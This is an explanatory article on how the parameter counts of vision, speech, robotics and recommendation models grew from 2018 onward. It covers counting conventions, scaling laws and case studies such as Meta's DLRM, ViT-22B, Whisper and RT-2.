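# Parameter counts of vision, speech, robotics and recommendation models, 2018 to 2026

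## What a parameter count measures, and how large models were in 2018

A machine-learning model is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. From 2018 to 2026, it grew very unevenly across fields. Recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see online, reached trillions of parameters, while most models for vision, speech and robotics stayed at a few billion or fewer. Some of that gap reflects how much computation the models do, but much of it comes from what people include in the count.

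A neural network layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers computes each output as a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant (the bias), so it has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights and 1,000 biases. Adding up the layers gives the parameter count for the whole model. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps the main public database of model sizes, calculates the count itself when developers describe a model's design but give no total. The *Estimation* page of the database's documentation shows this calculation for the original transformer, the 2017 design on which most language models build. The result is about 210 million parameters, close to the 213 million that the developers reported.

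### Dense models, mixtures of experts and embedding tables

A dense model uses all its parameters on every input, so a model with a billion parameters uses a billion numbers to process each image or word.

A mixture of experts breaks the link between parameter count and computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built language models around a layer of up to thousands of small networks, called experts. For each input, a gating network scores the experts and picks the top few. The layer runs only those and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. One of these models had 4,096 experts of about a million parameters each and used four at a time. Leaving out its vocabulary tables, it had 4.3 billion parameters and needed 8.9 million multiply-and-add steps per word. The best earlier dense model had 151 million parameters and needed 151 million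 steps. The new model was therefore 28 times larger by total count but did about a seventeenth of the work. It also predicted words slightly better after the same number of passes through the training text.

Developers of such models therefore tend to publish two numbers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, which are those used for any one token (a word or piece of a word). By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a mixture of experts costs less to run than a dense model with the same total count, but more than a dense model with the same active count.

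Embedding tables are a more extreme case. An embedding table holds one learned row of numbers for every user, item or other category, so its parameter count is rows times columns. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's design and profiles a sample model with eight tables, each of 1 million rows and 64 columns, or 512 million parameters in total. Looking up one row in each table reads only 512 of those parameters and takes essentially no arithmetic. Another million rows would add 64 million parameters but no extra work per lookup. The arithmetic happens in the ordinary layers that combine the rows, and the parameters in those layers, called non-embedding parameters, are a small minority of the total. A trillion-parameter recommendation model is therefore more like a very large lookup table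 with a modest network attached than like a trillion-parameter language model.

### Memory, computation and error

At 16-bit precision a parameter takes up 2 bytes, so a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes. Storing them at 8 bits halves that. *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) describes a phone speech recognizer built at Google that had 120 million parameters and took up 120 megabytes. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the training procedure stores extra numbers for each parameter. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit for training on a single graphics processor of the time at 1 to 2 billion parameters, although one processor could run a model of 20 billion.

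Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A dense transformer needs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to run, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, adds another 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this rule, along with a correction for text length that is small unless the text is very long relative to the model's width. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

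For a mixture of experts, the rule must use the active parameter count, and for an embedding table, the computation is close to zero. The rule also fails for convolutional networks, the dominant vision design in 2018, because they apply the same small filters across the whole image and so use each parameter many times. The largest network in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) had 829 million parameters and performed 153 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, or roughly 185 per parameter.

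More parameters usually mean fewer errors, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for how many fewer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for having limited training data. A and B scale the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. With those values, using ten times as many parameters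 cuts the parameter penalty by a little more than half and doesn't change the data penalty.

The formula explains how a smaller model can outperform a larger one. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.25. Hoffmann's team used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, giving penalties of about 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates beyond the runs used to fit it. The constants also apply only to language models, so vision and speech models need their own fits.

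Growth in size is easiest to state in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A doubling is about 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time in months is about 3.6 (12 × 0.301) divided by the yearly rate. At one order of magnitude per year, size doubles every 3.6 months, and at 0.1 it doubles every three years. Published growth rates and doubling times can differ slightly from this rule because of rounding. For example, Villalobos and colleagues give 0.5 orders of magnitude per year and a doubling time of 8 months, while the rule gives 7.2.

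### What goes into a published count

Language models also have an embedding table, with one row per token in the vocabulary. It hardly affects the total in a very large model, but in the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the input and output vocabulary tables make up 15 to 67% of all parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) left these tables out of its parameter count, while Hoffmann's team included them. For ten times the computation, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times larger, whereas Hoffmann's equal scaling of size and data implies about 3.2 times. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes part of this disagreement to the difference in counting.

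Small inaccuracies do less harm. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three ways to read the model sizes in Hoffmann's paper, up to 15.2% apart, and the main results barely changed whichever they used. Adding the same number of parameters to every model's count did change the trend, because it increased the small models' counts by a much larger percentage. Including a vocabulary table in the count has much the same effect.

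A parameter count also depends on which part of a system is counted. Some papers give only the size of the encoder, a network that turns an image or a sound into numbers that another network can use. *An Investigation Into On-device Personalization of End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (2019) describes a Google speech recognizer with 117 million parameters. The decoder, which produces the text, has 20 million, which leaves about 97 million for the encoder. Counting only the encoder makes little difference here, but it makes a large difference when a small encoder feeds a large language model.

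Frozen parameters raise a similar problem. Developers often take a backbone, the large pretrained part of a system, hold its parameters fixed and train only a small addition for a new task. When Mahajan and colleagues did this with a vision network, it scored 83.6% on ImageNet, the standard image-classification test, compared with 84.2% when they retrained the whole network. The system's accuracy clearly depended mostly on the frozen parameters, so counting only the newly trained ones would greatly understate its size.

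The largest model of a given year can be much larger than the typical one. In January 2017, Shazeer's team reported a mixture-of-experts model with 137 billion parameters, hundreds of times the size of the best-known language model of late 2018.

### Epoch AI's database

In late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, lists a parameter count for 2,377 of them (64%) and training computation for 1,429 (38%). Each entry has a confidence grade, which applies to the least certain of its figures for computation, parameters and data. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Coverage is best for language and vision. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives a June 2026 tally of 1,801 language models and 536 vision models since 2018. More specialized fields such as audio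 generation probably have worse coverage. For speech, robotics and recommendation, the original papers are often a better source.

Epoch AI marks 1,128 of the models as notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
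- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognized benchmark
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff

The citation threshold was 1,000 in 2022, and Epoch AI's front page for the database still gives that older figure.

A trend line through notable models therefore tracks a field's leading models, which are much larger than the typical model. Models can pass the cost test partly because they are big. Where a family comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most computation, and Villalobos and colleagues kept only the largest model from each paper in their 2022 analysis. Citations also take years to build up, so the newest models have to qualify mostly through cost, users or benchmark results, which probably makes expensive systems overrepresented at the recent end of the line. However, even a very large model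 may be missing from the line if its company keeps the size secret.

Mixing different kinds of parameters can also skew the trend line. Villalobos and colleagues excluded a 2014 word-embedding system of about 10 billion parameters as an outlier and warned that a few early mixture-of-experts models might be distorting the trend among the largest language models.

### Sizes in 2018

Robot models in 2018 were tiny. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained a network of just over 1.2 million parameters to pick up objects, using 580,000 grasp attempts by seven robot arms. The network succeeded on 96% of attempts with unfamiliar objects. It scored possible movements instead of proposing one directly. Before each movement, it scored 64 candidates and then 64 more drawn near the best of them, for a total of 128.

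Speech recognition models had to be small enough to run on a phone. The recognizer from He and colleagues had 117 million parameters in the version that output letters and 120 million in the version that output pieces of words. On voice searches, the larger version had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) of 6.8%, compared with 9.3% for an older type of system that used slightly more memory. The improvement came from better design and training.

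For language, the usual reference point is BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it alongside a 110-million-parameter version. The larger model averaged 82.1 on a set of language-understanding tasks and the smaller one 79.6. The biggest vision network from Mahajan's team had 829 million parameters and reached 85.4% on ImageNet after training on Instagram images and their hashtags. Among these dense models, the largest vision model in 2018 was therefore more than twice the size of the largest language model. It was exceptional for vision, though, as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had 25 million parameters.

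The recommendation models that Facebook was running already had more than 10 billion parameters in their embedding tables, about 30 times as many as BERT-Large, according to *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* (Park, Naumov and colleagues, 2018). The fully connected layers that did the arithmetic had 1 to 10 million. If only those layers are counted, a Facebook recommendation model was closer in size to the robot's grasping network than to BERT. Park and colleagues expected the tables to keep growing, since more categories and longer rows tended to improve predictions.

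## 2018 to mid-2022: language and recommendation models outgrow the rest

In July 2022 Villalobos and colleagues fitted trend lines to the parameter counts of 238 models that met Epoch AI's tests for notability. Their main finding was a sharp acceleration around 2018:

| Models | Number | Growth (orders of magnitude per year) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
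| 2018 to 2022, up to 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, 70 billion parameters and above | 27 | no trend | 0.00 |

When a single trend is fitted to all the models, the doubling time falls from about three years to four months. The last two rows split the recent models into two groups because very few had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. With that split, much of the 0.9 growth rate comes from a group of very large models that appeared from 2020 on. The rest of the field grew at little more than half that rate.

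The trend lines fit loosely. After 2018, a model's date explains less than a third of the variation in size on a logarithmic scale, as measured by R². The split fits are no tighter, and Villalobos's team warned that dividing so few models by both date and size risks overfitting. The total growth is also uncertain. For language models between 2018 and 2022, the paper gives five orders of magnitude and the team's web summary gives four, while a rate of 0.9 orders of magnitude per year over four years comes to 3.6.

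The comparison between fields is weaker still. Villalobos's team sorted the models into Language, Vision, Games and Other. All four grew at about 0.1 before 2018. Afterwards Language and Other grew fastest, Games slowed down, and Vision grew at a rate in between. But the team merged every field with fewer than 15 models into "Other", including speech recognition, drawing and multimodal models, and presumably recommendation, which fits none of the other three categories. The fast growth of "Other" is therefore not evidence that speech models in particular grew fast. The original papers are better evidence for speech and recommendation.

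### Language models and the parameter gap

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, has 540 billion. Both are dense models. PaLM is about 1,600 times the size of BERT-Large, which came out three and a half years earlier. That is growth of 0.9 orders of magnitude per year, the same rate as the single trend line. Size rose about 500-fold in under two years from BERT-Large to GPT-3, but only tripled in the next two years from GPT-3 to PaLM. This slowdown fits the flat trend among the largest models.

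Villalobos's team called the empty range between 20 and 70 billion parameters the "parameter gap". To test whether it could have arisen by chance, they simulated sets of 238 models scattered at random around one trend line, and estimated the probability of a gap that wide at about 1 in 100,000. When they simulated language models alone, the probability was 2%.

The team favored two explanations for the gap above 20 billion parameters. The first is hardware. A single machine with 8 or 16 graphics processors can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger has to be split across machines, which takes a lot of engineering, and a team that has done that work may as well build something much larger. The second is competition. Anyone who wanted to beat GPT-3 at writing text expected to need a model of similar size, while teams with other aims had little reason to go past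 20 billion. The team thought the evidence for competition was better but wasn't confident that it explained the whole gap, because an earlier tenfold jump in the size of language models had left no gap.

### How recommendation models reached 12 trillion parameters

Recommendation models had passed a trillion parameters by 2021. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that year, builds them on the design that Naumov and colleagues published, known as DLRM. The model estimates the probability that a particular person will click on a particular item:

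1. The inputs include categories, such as the user's ID or the pages that the user has recently viewed. Each kind of category has its own embedding table.
2. The model looks up the rows it needs. A user ID needs one row, and a list of twenty viewed pages needs twenty.
3. The model pools the rows from each table by adding them up position by position, so that twenty rows become one row of the same width.
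4. A small network turns the numerical inputs, such as the user's age or the time of day, into one more row of that width.
5. The model compares every pair of these rows by taking their dot product, a single number that measures how well two rows match. A second small network turns the results into a probability.

Mudigere, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models*, described three models that Meta was running in its products, and they show how far apart size and arithmetic can be:

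| | Model-A | Model-I | Model-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 793 billion | 332 billion | 12 trillion |
| FLOP per sample | 638 million | 60 million | 5 million |
| Embedding tables | thousands | hundreds | tens |
| Average row width | 93 | 92 | 256 |
| Average number of rows pooled | 15 | 70 | 20 |
| Network layers | 20 | 43 | 7 |
| Average layer size | 3,375 | 682 | 490 |

Model-A has one-fifteenth as many parameters as Model-F but does 128 times as much arithmetic per sample. At 2 FLOP per parameter, Model-F's 5 million FLOP corresponds to a network with about 2.5 million parameters, roughly twice the size of the 2018 robot grasping network. Model-A's 638 million FLOP corresponds to about 320 million parameters, close to BERT-Large. The layer sizes give similar estimates of 1.7 million parameters for Model-F (seven layers of 490 by 490 weights) and 228 million for Model-A (twenty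 layers of 3,375 by 3,375). A dense transformer with 12 trillion parameters, as many as Model-F, would need 24 trillion FLOP per token, nearly 5 million times what Model-F needs per sample.

The 12 trillion comes from a few enormous tables. Mudigere's team gave their size as about 10 billion rows by 256 columns, which is 2.56 trillion parameters per table, so four or five of them make up nearly the whole model. (Elsewhere in the paper they wrote that Model-F has a single massive table, but a single table of that width would need 47 billion rows.)

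Storing the model was the hard part. At 4 bytes per parameter, 12 trillion parameters take up 48 terabytes. The extra numbers needed for training, one per parameter, double the total to 96. Mudigere's team made two changes:

- They kept one of these extra numbers per row instead of one per parameter. With 256 parameters in a row, that nearly eliminated the second 48 terabytes.
- They stored the tables at 16-bit precision, which halved the remaining 48 to 24.

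The model then barely fit on 16 machines, which together had 128 graphics processors, 24 terabytes of ordinary memory and 4 terabytes of faster memory on the processors. The faster memory held copies of the rows in use. The system trained on 1.7 million samples per second.

The paper's test of prediction quality compared two ways of training the same model, Model-A, rather than two model sizes. It therefore doesn't show what Meta gained from having 12 trillion parameters.

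### The 100-trillion-parameter test

The largest parameter count of the period came from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) presented a training system that updates a recommendation model's embedding tables differently from its small network. Processors update the tables without waiting for one another, which is fast and does little harm because two samples rarely need the same row at the same moment. They synchronize their updates to the network because every sample changes all of it.

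For the capacity test, Lian's team started with a public set of 44 million advertising records, which needed only 540 million parameters in the embedding tables. They added randomly generated IDs until the tables reached 100 trillion parameters, while the rest of the model stayed at 12 million. Training ran on Google's cloud, with 30 large-memory machines holding the tables, and its speed stayed steady as the tables grew from 6.25 trillion to 100 trillion parameters.

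So the test showed that the system could store and update tables of that size at a useful speed. It didn't show whether a 100-trillion-parameter model makes better recommendations, because Lian's team didn't measure accuracy at that scale and random IDs carry no information about what people click on. There were also far too many rows for the data. At 128 numbers per row, 100 trillion parameters make about 780 billion rows, so one pass through the data could reach them all only if each of the 44 million records used nearly 18,000 different rows.

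The largest real model in the paper, which Kuaishou used to recommend videos, had 2 trillion parameters in its tables and 34 million outside them. The team did measure accuracy on this model, and the new training method matched the slower standard one.

### Whether larger tables still helped

Lian and colleagues wrote that every jump in size had brought a significant gain in quality, though their own experiments didn't test this. Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, did, using one of Meta's production-level models and its data. They enlarged and shrank the model in four ways: more rows per table, wider rows, wider layers in the final network, and wider layers in all the networks. They trained each version once through datasets of 5 million to 5 billion samples and fitted the loss with this formula:

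L(x) = αx^(−β) + γ

This works like the formula for language models, but it covers one resource at a time. Here x is the number of parameters, the number of samples or the amount of computation, and γ is the lower limit that the loss approaches as x grows.

More data kept helping, and with β at around 0.1, ten times as many samples removed about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Adding parameters barely reduced the loss at production scale, whichever way the team added them. Ardalani and colleagues concluded that parameter scaling was "out of steam" for this design. Yet they cited figures showing that Meta's recommendation models grew 20-fold in parameters from 2019 to 2021, while the training data grew only 2.4-fold.

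Neither route offered much further improvement. The team expressed every loss relative to the lowest one they had observed, and on that scale the floor was about 0.98, so even unlimited data would improve on their best model by only about 2%. That may still be worth paying for, since Lian's team estimated that a 0.1% drop in accuracy could cost a company about a million dollars in revenue.

The study's main weakness is its scale. The team kept each training run under a day on 8 to 16 graphics processors. A table row learns only from the samples that use it, so tables that were too large for 5 billion samples might still improve results with many more. The finding also applies to only one design. *Ad-Rec* (2023) reports similar results from enlarging DLRM models on its own data. It also reports faster learning from a new design with about half the parameters, although the researchers who proposed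 that design had an interest in showing that redesign works better than size. Later work summarized in *FuXi-α* (2025) found that extra computation helps DLRM less than it helps newer designs.

### Vision

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google built ViT-G, the largest dense vision model in these papers, for *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021). It has 1.84 billion parameters, only 2.2 times as many as the largest vision network from Mahajan's team in 2018. That is growth of about 0.1 orders of magnitude per year, the pace of all fields before 2018. GPT-3 has 95 times as many parameters as ViT-G, and PaLM has nearly 300 times as many.

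ViT-G does a lot of arithmetic for its size because a vision transformer cuts each image into patches and processes every patch as a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 256 patches. At 2 FLOP per parameter per patch, ViT-G's 1.84 billion parameters require about 940 billion FLOP per image, close to the 965 billion that Zhai's team reported. Model-F has 6,500 times as many parameters as ViT-G but does less than 1/100,000 as much arithmetic per input.

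Zhai's team chose ViT-G's size partly for convenience. They looked for the largest model that would fit in one processor core's memory, so that each core could hold a full copy and train on its own share of the images. To make room, they switched to a training procedure that stores fewer numbers besides the model's parameters.

They also trained smaller versions, starting from 5 million parameters, on between 1 million and 3 billion images, and fitted a scaling law for the error rate E:

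E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

C is the computation spent on training, and c is the error floor. The constant d accounts for the images that even a model with almost no training gets right by guessing. Larger vision models were worth building partly because they needed far fewer training images. In tests of learning from ten labeled examples per class, a model with 5.5 million parameters had to train on nearly 100 times as many images as one with 303 million to do equally well. Only the large models kept improving as the data grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images. But returns were shrinking, and the very largest models were already starting to fall short of the straight power law.

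ViT-G set an ImageNet accuracy record of 90.45%. A model with 480 million parameters, about a quarter as many, had set the previous record of 90.2%. That smaller model also beat the 829-million-parameter network of 2018 by almost five percentage points, so better training had raised accuracy more than larger size had.

In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) replaced part of every second layer of a vision transformer with 32 experts, of which each image patch used two. Their largest model, V-MoE, had 14.7 billion parameters, and they believed it was the largest vision model at the time. It scored 90.35% on ImageNet, marginally below ViT-G, which had an eighth as many parameters. If V-MoE's total parameter count is used as the 2021 figure for vision, the field's growth since 2018 is 0.4 orders of magnitude per year instead of 0.1.

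The experts were mainly a way to save computation. One of Riquelme's smaller models, with 3.4 billion parameters, took half as much computation to train as a dense model with 656 million parameters. It scored slightly higher on the large image collection used for training and slightly lower on ImageNet.

### Speech

Speech models grew faster than dense vision models, partly because they started from recognizers designed for phones. The influential *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) learns from recordings without transcripts by working out which sounds belong in hidden stretches of audio. Its larger version has 317 million parameters, according to *Bringing NURC/SP to Digital Life* (2022). Much larger models then used the same method. *XLS-R* (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced models of 0.3 to 2 billion parameters, trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. *BigSSL* (Zhang, Park and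 colleagues, 2021) describes Google encoders of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on about a million hours of YouTube audio.

Both projects improved on earlier results, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from model size. XLS-R cut error rates by 14 to 34% from the best earlier work, but it also trained on roughly nine times as much data as its predecessor, which had about 300 million parameters. Zhang's team needed only 3% of the transcribed recordings to match the best earlier result on Google's voice searches. The benefit of their large models shrank as they added more transcripts.

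Google and Facebook each trained a speech recognition model with 10 billion parameters but released neither. Li, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling End-to-End Models for Large-Scale Multilingual ASR*, trained Google's on 359,000 hours of transcribed voice searches in 15 languages. Separate 140-million-parameter models for each language had an average word error rate of 9.29%. A single model with 1 billion parameters lowered the rate to 9.07%, and one with 10 billion lowered it to 9.04%, or about one fewer error in every 300.

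At Facebook, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling ASR Improves Zero and Few Shot Learning*, varied the data as well as the size. They compared English models with encoders of 1 billion and 10 billion parameters:

| Hours of training speech | Change in word error rate from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.3% more errors |
| 130,000 | 2.2% more errors |
| 1.3 million | 4.0% fewer errors |

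The 10-billion-parameter model outperformed the 1-billion-parameter model only with the most data, and even then the gain was modest for ten times the parameters. It also did worse on some specialized tasks. After further training on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder, the larger model had a word error rate of 15.8%, against 14.8% for the smaller one. Xiao's team also tried mixtures of experts with up to 40 billion parameters and saw no improvement.

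Data quality may have held the larger model back. Most of the 1.3 million hours came from Facebook videos without human transcripts, so the team used a 1-billion-parameter model to transcribe them. The 10-billion-parameter model therefore learned largely from the smaller model's output, including its mistakes.

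## Late 2022 to 2024: very large vision and robot models, then smaller ones

In February 2023, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) described Google's ViT-22B, a dense vision model with 21.7 billion parameters. It was more than five times the size of the previous largest, ViT-e, which had 3.9 billion. ViT-G had 1.84 billion. The largest dense vision model had grown 26-fold since the 829-million-parameter network of 2018, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude per year. About half of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, came from the step between ViT-e and ViT-22B.

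### ViT-22B

ViT-22B has 48 layers, the same number as ViT-G, but each layer is 3.7 times as wide. A layer's parameter count rises roughly with the square of its width, so the extra width explains nearly all the difference in size.

The usual training recipe failed at around 8 billion parameters, where the loss diverged after a few thousand steps. Dehghani's team traced the problem to attention, the part of a transformer that lets each image patch use information from the others. Attention computes two lists of numbers for every patch, a query and a key. The dot product of one patch's query with another patch's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In the failing models, the scores became extremely large, and softmax put almost all the weight on a single patch.

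The fix was to normalize the queries and keys before comparing them:

weights = softmax(LN(XW_Q) · LN(XW_K)ᵀ / √d)

X holds the numbers that represent the patches, W_Q and W_K are the learned weights that produce the queries and keys, and d is the length of each query. LN is layer normalization, which rescales each query and key to a standard size. This keeps the scores from growing too large, and with this change the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally.

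To measure what the extra parameters gained, the team froze each model and trained only a single linear layer on top:

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | 1.84 billion | 88.98% | 69.55% |
| ViT-e | 3.93 billion | 89.26% | 71.54% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 89.51% | 74.30% |

ViT-22B is 12 times the size of ViT-G and made about 5% fewer errors on ImageNet and 16% fewer on ObjectNet, a harder test with photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. ImageNet scores were probably already too close to the maximum to show much of the benefit. Even so, retraining a smaller model produced a higher ImageNet score than freezing a larger one. ViT-G had already reached 90.45% when Zhai's team retrained the whole network on larger images.

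The gain also depended on how much labeled data the new task offered. One test was segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or surface. With only 1,200 labeled training images, ViT-22B scored 44.7 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct regions, 2.3 points more than ViT-G. With more labeled images, the two models' scores converged. This fits the earlier finding that large vision models need fewer examples to learn.

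ViT-22B, the largest vision model, was much closer to the language models of its time in training computation than in parameter count. It trained for 177,000 steps with about 65,000 images in each, or 11.5 billion images in total, which is roughly three passes through a collection of 4 billion. At 256 patches per image, the model processed about 2.9 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, two-thirds of the computation used to train Chinchilla, which has more than three times the parameters. PaLM was 25 times the size of ViT-22B, but Google trained it on only 780 billion tokens, so it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six or seven times as much as ViT-22B.

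### Whisper

Speech researchers had already trained models of 8 to 10 billion parameters in 2021, with modest results. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters, fewer than the largest XLS-R model and about a fifth as many as Google's largest BigSSL encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, scaled up the transcribed training data instead, collecting 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. That is nearly twice as much as Google's 10-billion-parameter recognizer was trained on.

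Many online transcripts come from speech recognition software. Radford's team filtered these out by looking for signs such as text in all capitals or without commas. Facebook's 10-billion-parameter model was trained mostly on machine transcripts, so Whisper's training data was better as well as more varied.

The team released Whisper in five sizes. Averaging the word error rates that they reported for each test gives these figures:

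| Parameters | 14 English test sets | Audiobooks in 7 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 39 million | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| 74 million | 18.9% | 23.0% |
| 244 million | 14.0% | 13.9% |
| 769 million | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| 1.55 billion | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| 1.55 billion, trained longer | 12.1% | 7.4% |

(The English sets include noisy meetings and phone calls, so the two columns don't show which languages Whisper handles best.)

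The first few increases in size greatly reduced errors. The last increase doubled the parameters but removed less than 1% of the errors in English and about 6% of those in other languages. Keeping the largest model the same size but training it 2.5 times as long, with extra measures against memorizing the data, removed another 15% of the errors in other languages.

Whisper's accuracy in English may have been near its limit, since professional transcribers beat it by only a fraction of a percentage point on a sample of 25 recordings. Other languages mainly lacked data. Across languages, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in hours of transcribed speech. But more data also brought diminishing returns. Increasing the 769-million-parameter model's training data from 54,000 hours to the full 680,000 lowered its English error rate only from 10.9% to 9.9%. Radford and colleagues couldn't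 tell whether the models were too small for that much data or whether adding data would soon stop helping.

Whisper's main advantage was its accuracy on unfamiliar recordings. It matched the error rate of a version of wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech, the audiobook dataset that model had trained on, but averaged 55% fewer errors on other English test sets. On recordings of the European Parliament, however, Whisper had a word error rate of 13.6%, against 10.6% for a 1-billion-parameter XLS-R model, perhaps because XLS-R had trained on recordings from the same source.

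### Robots: from 35 million parameters to 562 billion

Robot models stayed small because a robot has to choose its next movement quickly. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google model that follows written instructions, such as to pick up a can or open a drawer. People take 2 to 4 seconds to do these tasks. To avoid being much slower, the robot had to choose a movement at least three times a second, which left the model less than a tenth of a second per choice after other delays.

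RT-1 therefore has only 35 million parameters, with 16 million in the part that processes the images and the instruction and 19 million in the transformer that picks the movement. To save more time, it condenses each camera image from 81 tokens to 8 before passing it to the transformer. It learned from 130,000 demonstrations, which 13 robots collected over 17 months, and succeeded on 97% of the instructions it had trained on.

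Three months later Google announced *PaLM-E*, a model with 16,000 times as many parameters (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023). It combines two existing models, PaLM with 540 billion parameters and ViT-22B with 22 billion, for a total of 562 billion. ViT-22B turns camera images into tokens that PaLM can process alongside words.

PaLM-E writes the next step of a plan as text, such as finding a sponge, and a much smaller model moves the robot to carry it out. In the kitchen experiments, the smaller model was RT-1. In a tabletop experiment, PaLM-E issued one instruction per second while the smaller model used there produced five movements per second. PaLM-E's 562 billion parameters are therefore the size of a planner and shouldn't go on the same trend line as RT-1's.

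It is also unclear how much a robot gained from a planner of that size. Driess and colleagues compared versions with 12 and 84 billion parameters on three simulated planning tasks, and the larger did better on two. The full-size model's clearest advantage was in language. After training on images and robot data, the 12-billion-parameter version lost 87% of its performance at generating text, while the largest lost 4%.

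The first very large model to control a robot's movements directly was RT-2, from July 2023. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning a robot policy built on a model trained on images and text. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (*RT-2*, 2023) trained models that could already answer questions about pictures to produce movements in the same way as they produce words. Each movement is a string of eight whole numbers. Six give the change in the hand's position and rotation, one sets the gripper, and one indicates whether the task is finished.

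The largest version has 55 billion parameters. ViT-22B accounts for 22 billion of them and a language backbone for another 32 billion (the figures are rounded). Here is how it compared with smaller versions and with RT-1:

| Model | Parameters | Familiar tasks | New objects, backgrounds and rooms | Symbols, reasoning and recognizing people | Movements per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | 92% | 32% | 17% | 3 |
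| RT-2, built on PaLI-X | 5 billion | – | 44% | – | about 5 |
| RT-2, built on PaLM-E | 12 billion | 93% | 62% | 40% | – |
| RT-2, built on PaLI-X | 55 billion | 91% | 62–63% | 60% | 1 to 3 |

On familiar tasks, the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 was no better than a model with less than a thousandth as many parameters. In unfamiliar situations, however, it beat the 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 by 19 percentage points.

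The 12-billion-parameter version did just as well with new objects, backgrounds and rooms, so size can't be the whole explanation. Its original training may have helped, because it included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though no movements. The smaller model fell well behind on instructions that depend more on general knowledge, such as moving a can to a picture of a particular celebrity. Pretraining mattered even more than size. When Brohan and colleagues trained the 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on robot data alone, its success rate in unfamiliar situations fell from 44% to 9%.

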